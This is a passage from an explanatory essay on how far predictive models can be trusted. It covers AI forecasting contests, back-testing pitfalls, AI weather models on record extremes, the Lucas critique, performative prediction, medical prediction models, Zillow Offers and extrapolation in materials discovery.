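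### Results against the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run six contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional forecasters, which it calls Pros. It compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots and keeps the Pros' forecasts hidden from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for the actual outcome)

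*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
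| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 is like the Pros giving the actual outcome 61% when the bots gave it 50%, and a score of −0.26 is like 50.1% against 50%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the teams were close, but the result doesn't show which was better.

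The bots' success depends on choosing and combining the best of them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. In a ranking of individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information, according to Telling the Future, so the comparison isn't purely between people and machines.

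Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records on a benchmark that the institute runs. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On short-term questions about public events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

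### When the status quo changes

A forecaster can have a good average score and still forecast change poorly. Suppose the Pros always give a 10% chance that the status quo will end, and the bots always give 5%. When nothing changes, the bots gain 5.4 points on the Pros, because 100 × ln(0.95/0.90) is 5.4. When the status quo ends, they lose 69.3. The bots would therefore finish ahead by an average of 1.7 points per question if one question in 20 brought a change, but behind by 2.1 if one in ten did.

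There is some evidence that language models lean towards predicting no change. *HouseholdBench* (2026) asked models to predict the economic behaviour of individual households. Three leading models predicted the most common outcome too often, and that outcome was usually no change. The bias was largest in two tasks about what unemployed workers would be doing a month later. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, examined the questions on which one model had beaten others in the company's own test on past events. Most of the wins were correct "no" answers to questions about whether something would happen by a deadline.

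Leaning towards the status quo is often sensible. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Metaculus tells the models in its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly, but this advice stops helping when a break comes.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, worries that AI systems will make the opposite mistake and react too quickly. On ForecastBench, forecasters can see the current price on questions that come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to such prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. It describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, and they were right. This is weak evidence, because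 it is one case from a company that sells a competing service. *Not So Fast* also says that Metaculus's Pros lead by a large margin, which does not fit the 2026 results. But the mechanism is plausible, and a bot could well be too slow on one question and too quick on another.

The published averages do not show how well bots forecast when the status quo ends. Scoring only the questions on which something changed would not show this either, because a forecaster who always predicted change would do best. A fairer check would take all the questions to which the bots gave about a 10% chance of change and see whether about 10% of them did change, in both quiet and turbulent months. Each contest also lasts only a few months, so the contests have included few of the lasting changes in conditions that would test a forecaster most.

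### Traps in testing on past events

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often back-test their systems instead. In a back-test, a model receives information up to some past date and forecasts events that have since happened. The Hindustan Times reports that start-ups repeat these tests with the same questions, changing their bots' instructions and information each time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how such tests can give a model credit for knowledge it should not have.

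Sometimes the choice of test questions reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use the question because the answer is known to be no. But a model that knows it is 2025 can work this out without forecasting. She would have turned 100 only in 2026, so the question could be in the test only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the test date.

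Questions written afterwards from news reports have another fault. News covers what happened far more than what didn't, and the resulting questions can be so specific that nobody would think to ask them beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are of this kind.

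Search engines can also leak later information into a back-test. Pages get edited without their dates being updated, and today's ranking methods reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. A bot back-tested on the eve of the pandemic might get a hint of the break from the ranking alone, even if every page it read predated the pandemic.

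A model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to predict, because the knowledge cutoff its developer publishes is only approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between Presidents Biden and Xi. This could have been a guess, since in October people were already discussing a meeting. Testing only on events after the model's release is safer. Even without a leak, a later cutoff helps, and FutureSearch acknowledges that the model it examined had better knowledge of the news just before the test dates than older models did.

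Contests on future events can also overstate a model's skill. A model can appear to match human ability by copying forecasts that people have posted online. It can also win by gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one side's win as certain gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1, an average of 0.5. Gambling is less accurate on average, but if ten entrants gamble independently, about five of them will finish ahead of every honest forecaster.

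The same caution applies to profits from betting. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Leaked answers could not explain that profit, because the events had not happened yet when the bets were made. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many traders will include some luck. FutureSearch's gain of 6% since June on $100,000 is probably more typical.

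### Can anyone validate a language model as a forecaster?

In *Forecasting*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, Denning (2025) advises against using language models wherever people need reliable predictions. He describes validating a model as running it many times and measuring how far its output is from what really happens. Engineers have done this for mathematical models of computer networks, which calculate, to within 5%, how much work a network completes. To use such a model for prediction, they must also assume that it will stay valid and that they can supply the right future inputs. For example, engineers planning to install new servers must estimate the servers' speed and workload, and they can measure the error in those estimates only once the servers are running.

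Denning argues that language models fail at the first step because a conversation or a summary has no single correct version to measure against. The models also state falsehoods, which he considers inherent in their design, and he calls them notoriously bad at logic and mathematics.

The argument about correct answers does not apply to forecasting contests. If a bot gives a 30% chance that a company will apply for a stock-market listing by March, everyone knows by the end of March whether it did. Metaculus has collected hundreds of such answers and measured the errors, which is the kind of validation Denning asks for. A bot may well rely on a false statement in its reasoning, but if that makes its forecasts worse, its score will be worse too. The remark about mathematics is out of date, because language models have since solved important open problems.

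His warning about the assumptions behind a prediction still applies. A good record on short-term questions in 2026 is evidence about similar questions in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about a forecast for 2035, or about a year in which a war or financial crisis changes how governments and markets behave. Users still need to check a system's record on the kind of question they care about, and check again when its developer replaces the underlying language model.

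This warning applies equally to the ordinary neural networks that Denning recommends instead. He relies on a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any bounded continuous function to any desired accuracy, and he says this holds even for inputs outside the training set. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists for inputs within a fixed range. Training may not find that network, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs outside that range. Short-term weather prediction, one of the successes he lists, shows why these limits matter.

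### AI weather models and record extremes

Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. To forecast several days ahead, they use each prediction as the starting point for the next. The best of them match or beat the leading physics-based models on average.

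In *Science Advances*, Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors on records at nearly every forecast horizon. The AI models forecast too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. Their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken, which would favour a model that predicted extremes too often, cannot explain why the AI models predicted too few overall. The three AI models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better.

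An AI model can be more accurate than a physics-based model on average but less accurate on record temperatures, because records are rare. Suppose that two of every 1,000 forecasts concern a record. The AI model has an average error of 1.8°C on ordinary days and 6°C on records, while the physics-based model has average errors of 2°C and 4°C. Over all 1,000 forecasts, the AI model's average error is 1.81°C, about 10% lower than the physics-based model's 2.00°C, even though its errors on records are 50% larger.

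Training contributes to the problem in two ways. A new local record is outside anything in that place's past, so the network must extrapolate, whereas the physical equations still hold at temperatures never measured before. Many AI models also learn by minimising squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 40 or 60 metres per second, a forecast of 50 has the smallest expected squared error. A model trained this way therefore tends to underestimate the strength of severe storms.

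Sun and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of the model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data, and another from data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. Both forecast global weather overall about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the gap in the second version's training. But that version could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones.

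Removing the strong storms from only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts less. The model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 cyclones there, apparently because it had learned about them from other oceans. It could not, however, extrapolate from weak storms to the strongest ones. For this kind of model, a storm that is unprecedented in one region is therefore much less of a problem than one that is unprecedented everywhere.

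Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how well AI can forecast when it has relevant examples. It has predicted storms' paths very accurately, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

This success doesn't contradict the results of Sun and colleagues. DeepMind trained the version it released in 2025 on general weather data and nearly 5,000 past cyclones, without withholding the strong ones. A hurricane's path also depends largely on the winds around it, which can be ordinary even when the hurricane is exceptionally strong. The model's average accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well it will forecast the next hurricane's path, but a much weaker guide to how well it would forecast the strength of a hurricane more intense than any on record.

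## What goes wrong when predictions are used to choose actions?

Many outcomes, unlike the path of a hurricane, depend on what people do about a prediction. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road fills up. The app learned its rule from traffic that its advice had not yet affected. Acting on a prediction can therefore break a trend, just as a pandemic or a new law can. Prescription, the use of predictions to choose actions, also has a problem before anyone acts, because the model's training data already contain the effects of earlier decisions.

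### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists used models fitted to past data to compare possible government policies. Lucas (1976) objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the relations in such a model come from people's decisions about spending, investment and prices, which depend partly on the policy in force. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the relations change too. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

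One of his examples concerns inflation and output. When the price of a product rises, its seller can't tell at once whether all prices are rising or demand for that product has grown, so unexpected inflation leads sellers to produce more. Suppose output is 0.5% above its trend for each percentage point of inflation above what sellers expected. As long as sellers expect 2% and inflation varies irregularly around that figure, the data show a steady relation, with 4% inflation accompanying output 1% above trend. A government might conclude that 6% inflation every year would keep output 2% above trend. It would get the extra output at first, but once sellers expected 6%, output would return to its trend.

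The resulting errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment as if companies expected the credit to be permanent. A temporary credit gives companies a reason to buy now what they would otherwise buy later, as a one-week sale does for shoppers. In Lucas's model, a credit that comes and goes every other year has a larger effect, when it is switched on, than a permanent one, by a factor of

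(2 + r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. With r at 14% and d at 15%, the factor is about 7. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, it is about 4.5. These figures assume that companies adjust their equipment within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting them and correcting for recent errors. These corrections can track gradual changes in behaviour, but they don't show how people would respond to an untried policy. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model's policy advice is sound.

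The critique doesn't establish which relations will shift, or how soon. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied what happened after October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring down inflation. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates clearly shifted, but he found little direct effect on the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982. Bond traders lose money if they ignore a new policy, which may be why their behaviour changed sooner.

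### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical version of the problem. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that result from its own use, no other model has a smaller average error. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model again.

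Suppose the organiser of a weekly market forecasts attendance in hundreds of visitors. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders, who attract more visitors, so attendance averages 10 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, attendance averages 10. The retrained model then forecasts 10, and attendance averages 15. The next forecasts are 15, then 17.5, approaching 20, where the forecast and the average attendance agree. Each retraining halves the remaining gap to 20 because the response, the change in average attendance for each unit of the forecast, is 0.5.

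| Response to the forecast | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They approach 20 |
| −0.5 (people avoid predicted crowds) | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | They approach 6.67, alternating above and below it |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | They rise by 10 each time |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | They rise faster each time |

In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

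ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how steeply the error rises on either side of its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. In the market example, with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the response must be less than 1 in absolute value. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to converge.

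A stable model does not always have the smallest error of the models the bank could use. The following numbers illustrate an example from the same paper. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. For each percentage point that a group's prediction rises or falls from 50%, its actual default rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the resulting default rates. A model that predicts 83% and 17% leads to rates of 77% and 23%. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions push the groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

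Neither stability nor a small error means that the borrowers are better off. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictions are valuable.

The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so the way people respond must not change. An outside shock would violate that assumption, and retraining after a shock is a separate problem.

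### Patterns left by past treatment

Acting on a model's predictions can be dangerous even before the model has influenced anyone. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was effective enough that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

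This is confounding by past decisions, since the records mix the effect of asthma with the effect of the care that asthma patients usually received. It differs from performativity because the misleading pattern is already in the training data. Tests on held-out patients don't reveal the problem. Those patients received the same kind of care, so a model that rates asthma as low-risk scores better on them. Caruana (2022) notes in a talk that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, which is what the model learned to predict.

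The project's neural networks had learned from the same data and were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project team nevertheless chose logistic regression because its users could see and correct the weight on asthma, while similar errors in a neural network, for example about pregnant women, might have gone unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each input on a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the 14,199 patients in the other dataset, but it learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. An expert can delete or redraw a graph, but only after recognising that it is wrong.

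Confounding and performativity can also combine. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and that a hospital gives intensive care only to patients with a predicted risk above 10%. A model trained on the old records predicts 5%, so the hospital sends these patients home and 30% die. The retrained model predicts 30%, the hospital returns them to intensive care, and 5% die. The next model predicts 5% again. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which retraining alternates forever between two answers.

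### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In the asthma example, the deaths would have contradicted the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which the harm instead makes a model look better. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

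Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with treatment and 20% without it. When the centre treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, which doubles the gap in survival between the groups and raises the AUC to 0.71. The model ranks patients better than before, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

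A beneficial policy can lower a model's AUC, which measures how well the model separates people who will have an outcome from those who won't. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those people's risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

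| Earlier policy | Policy based on the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies would reveal this mismatch, but a treatment that saved lives would also cause one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have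 changed the treatment only where it has no effect.

These results make real models harder to evaluate. In an outside test, the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). In principle, a better model could produce the same figure. Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, a model raises an alert for 60 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 60. Sixty patients then develop sepsis, 40 of them without an alert, so the model appears to have missed 67% of cases when it actually missed 40%. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that this happened in the Epic test, but they have no evidence that it did.

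A self-fulfilling prediction can also hide a later break in the trend. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that level, they stop getting ECMO and more of them may die. ECMO might later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital could not learn this from its records because no transplant patients would be receiving it.

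### Zillow Offers

In 2018, the US property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

In the third quarter of that year, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). GeekWire reported that its inventory grew from 3,142 homes to 9,790. Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 per home in inventory, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 of the homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. That was $400,000 per home, so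 a 2% margin was only about $8,000. GeekWire later reported that the business lost $881 million in 2021.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices, which he said had proved far less predictable than the company expected. On a call with investors, Zillow Group said it had tested its plan with historical data and many simulations. The pandemic then froze the housing market and afterwards sent prices up at an unprecedented rate. The forecasts were at times too high and at times too low, by much more than the company had modelled as possible. Zillow also overestimated its losses. Write-downs for the last two quarters of 2021 came to $405 million, $160 million less than the midpoint of its predicted range, because homes sold for more than it expected.

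Accounts differ on how much of the loss was the model's fault. When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company had in fact misread the market and overpaid. Bisnow added that the business had never made a profit and that its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad had begun to buy fewer homes that summer, wary that the market was hard to predict. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow also mentioned low returns and the small share of its customers that the business served.

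Zillow lost more because it bought so many homes. If it had kept its stock at 3,142 homes, the same average error per home would have cost about $98 million instead of $304 million. A forecaster who knows that prices are unusually uncertain can still give a reasonable central forecast, but managers then have to decide how much money to risk on it.

Buying homes based on a forecast also creates a bias toward overpaying that a test on all homes would miss. Suppose a model has identical data for three houses worth $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. It values each at $400,000, which is right on average. If the company offers that price, the owner of the most valuable house refuses and the other two accept, so the company pays $800,000 for houses worth $780,000. Zillow's reported losses do not show how much of its overpayment arose this way.

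### The dispute over predictive optimization

Zillow mostly put its own money at risk, but when a model makes predictions about people, its errors may harm them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) apply the term "predictive optimization" to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. One example is a system that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime if released before trial. They argue that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can justify it.

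Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. They found 47 real applications and examined the eight most consequential, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. They considered seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data may differ from the one that matters.
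- The training data rarely match the people the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and technical changes to the system can't fully correct this.
- A proper way to appeal would cancel much of the saving from automation.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They concluded that all seven applied to all eight systems, though they supplied some of the arguments themselves where the literature had gaps.

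An imaginary US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk illustrates the objections. Some families move to richer neighbourhoods because the model rates people there as safer. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the initial reduction in accidents. Both changes are performative, meaning that using the model causes them, so neither would appear in a test on past data.

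Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many decisions resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real-world problem in which one could choose the best action without a causal model. The earlier decision about the hospital ward supports their view, since it depended on how much good the ward would do.

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that human decisions also rest on past patterns. A judge who has never seen a risk score still draws on experience of earlier defendants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials rarely test whether their rules achieve their aims. Doctors can fulfil their own predictions too. If they stop treatment because they consider it futile, the patient's death appears to prove them right. *Artificial intelligence and medical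 futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which might make AI no worse than doctors in this respect. It also warns that this influence spreads as more people use AI. Hospitals that use the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas doctors judging for themselves will make different ones.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues emphasise comparing a system with the decisions an organisation would make without it. They cite mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a system that warns Wisconsin schools about likely dropouts suggested little or no effect.

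The seven objections identify real risks, but a flawed system may still do better than the judge or rule it would replace. The Georgia State result also counts against rejecting all use of data to decide whom to help, although the trial tested the advising and the predictions together. The demand that developers provide evidence is much harder to dismiss, because anyone who claims a system is better than human judgement needs evidence for that comparison, and accuracy on past cases does not provide it.

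### What experiments and causal models add, and what they cost

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a medical model with a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model. Researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. This measures the combined effect of the predictions and what doctors do with them. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is cheaper, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

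A trial can also show that a tool makes no difference because its users mostly disregard its advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching unemployed people with support programmes. The tool based its recommendations on the estimated effect of each programme, as advocates of causal methods advise, but the caseworkers largely ignored them.

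Trials need many patients. If a model would reduce deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction by the usual standard of significance. Randomising doctors requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the number in each group roughly doubles to 6,300. Trials can also take years, during which the model or the patients may change.

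Some trials would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues note that researchers usually can't randomise patients' care just to get better training data, and no hospital would withhold intensive care from asthma patients for that purpose. Randomising doctors' access to an unproven model is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows which group will do better.

The Lucas critique also applies to experiments. If a government tests a tax credit for one year, the way companies respond may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent credit. A bank that tries a new lending rule on 1% of its applicants won't learn how people would adapt once everyone knew the rule.

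Causal models aim to predict the effect of an action directly. For patients with characteristics x, the quantity to estimate is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

which is the average difference between their outcomes with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, this is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, so a centre that knew these numbers would treat the second group. Its own records could not provide them, because it had treated everyone and had no untreated patients for comparison. Even when records include both kinds of patient, a causal model needs data on whatever led doctors to treat some and not others.

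Lucas proposed a similar remedy for economics, which was to model how people's decisions depend on the policy itself. In his inflation example, the modeller needs a theory of how sellers form their expectations, and that theory may be wrong. Lucas thought the approach could work only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand, because no model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He concluded that policymakers must tell citizens what the policy is if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

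## Can a model find what lies outside its data?

The search for candidates, the first sense of prospecting, avoids one of the main problems of prescription, because testing a compound does not change whether it works. But the candidates most worth finding are often unlike anything in the training data. A battery company wants a material better than every known one, and an investor hopes to find a business that nobody has tried.

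### Ranking candidates before testing them

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model a search through possible combinations. If a drug can contain or lack each of N ingredients, there are 2^N combinations, so 30 ingredients give more than a billion. A predictive model gives each combination a probability of success, and the searcher tests them from most to least likely. The search ends with the first success, or when the next combination's predicted chance of success is too small to justify the cost of a test.

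Suppose 1% of a laboratory's untested compounds work, a test costs $1,000, and a working compound is worth $50,000. A test then breaks even at a 2% chance of success. A model correctly gives its top ten compounds a 20% chance each, the next twenty 5% each, and all the others less than 2%. The laboratory will test at most 30 compounds, and the result of one test doesn't affect the other compounds' chances.

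| | Tests in random order | Tests in ranked order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first test succeeds | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of a success within 30 tests | 26% | 96% |
| Average number of tests before the search ends | 26 | 5.8 |
| Average profit | −$13,000 | $42,000 |

The search isn't worth starting without the ranking. A better model can also rule out compounds that used to seem worth testing. The shorter list may slightly increase the laboratory's chance of finding nothing, but its average profit rises because it wastes fewer tests.

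A model can help choose what to test even if it forecasts poorly. Forecasting success for each of the twenty compounds with a 5% chance would be wrong 19 times out of 20 on average, but testing them all costs $20,000 and produces, on average, one success worth $50,000. The predicted values can also be far off, as long as their order is roughly right. If three alloys have strengths of 100, 150 and 200 and a model predicts 80, 85 and 90, it underestimates the best alloy by more than half but still ranks it first.

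When successes differ in value, the candidate most likely to succeed is not always the best one to test first. Agrawal and colleagues use a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that a searcher choosing between two candidates with the same expected value should start with the riskier one. For example, suppose compound A has a 10% chance of being worth $500,000, compound B has a 50% chance of being worth $100,000, each test costs $10,000, and the laboratory can sell only one product. Testing A first earns $76,000 on average, and testing B first earns $75,000. Testing A first earns more because the laboratory can skip the second test if A works, whereas it would still be worth testing A after B works.

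Better predictions make testing the bottleneck, since a laboratory that can run 30 tests a year gains little from a list of 10,000 promising compounds. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss testing some unpromising candidates to improve the model. This would give the laboratory some of the feedback it otherwise lacks on rejected compounds, but would mean fewer successes now.

### Beyond the training range

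The model in the example had the right probabilities, but these are much harder to get for candidates better than anything in the training data. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues tested this in *Known Unknowns* (2025) by withholding the 5% of materials or molecules with the highest values of a property. They also withheld a random 5% of the rest, to compare errors inside and outside the training range. The table shows average errors for CrabNet, a leading neural network for materials, and for a method that Segal and colleagues adapted for the purpose.

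| Property | Model | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (gigapascals) | CrabNet | 8.0 | 59.3 |
| | Adapted method | 13.1 | 47.4 |
| Strength of steel (megapascals) | CrabNet | 52 | 740 |
| | Adapted method | 156 | 591 |

CrabNet's errors were 7 and 14 times as large outside the range, partly because its predictions rarely exceeded the highest values in its training data. The adapted method starts from a known material and predicts the effect of the new material's differences from it. If replacing one element with its neighbour in the periodic table made known materials stiffer, the method can predict a similar change in stiffness for a material that was not in its training data. It was more accurate outside the range but less accurate inside it.

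The adapted method identified 34% of the materials with extreme resistance to compression, compared with 20% for CrabNet. On three of its twelve materials tasks, it identified fewer than 1% of the extreme materials. One of these tasks was predicting the strength of steel, where no method classed any of the strongest steels as extreme. But when Segal and colleagues looked only at the ranking, the adapted method's top picks had a precision of 0.67, adjusted for how rare extreme steels are, while the other three methods scored zero. As in the example of the three alloys, the predicted values were too low but their order was still useful. The test contained only about 16 extreme steels, so the 0.67 is rough.

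The difficulty of extrapolating depends on how new data differ from the training data, as well as how far they are from it. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (Sugiura and Mizoguchi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation. In continuous extrapolation, the new materials have more extreme values or new combinations of elements, but the same kinds of chemical bonding as the training data. In discontinuous extrapolation, they belong to a kind of material that the training data barely cover.

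In one test, models trained on alloys in a 2018 database predicted the formation energy, which indicates stability, of alloys added by 2021. An ordinary neural network had a typical error of 0.332 electronvolts per atom within the training range and 2.778 beyond it. Sugiura and Mizoguchi took networks pretrained on other materials, froze them, and fitted only a simple regression to their output. This reduced the errors to 0.151 and 0.881. A simple regression can continue a slope past the last training value, as the line 100 + 2t does. The error beyond the range was still nearly six times the error within it, but the predictions ranked the alloys by stability roughly correctly.

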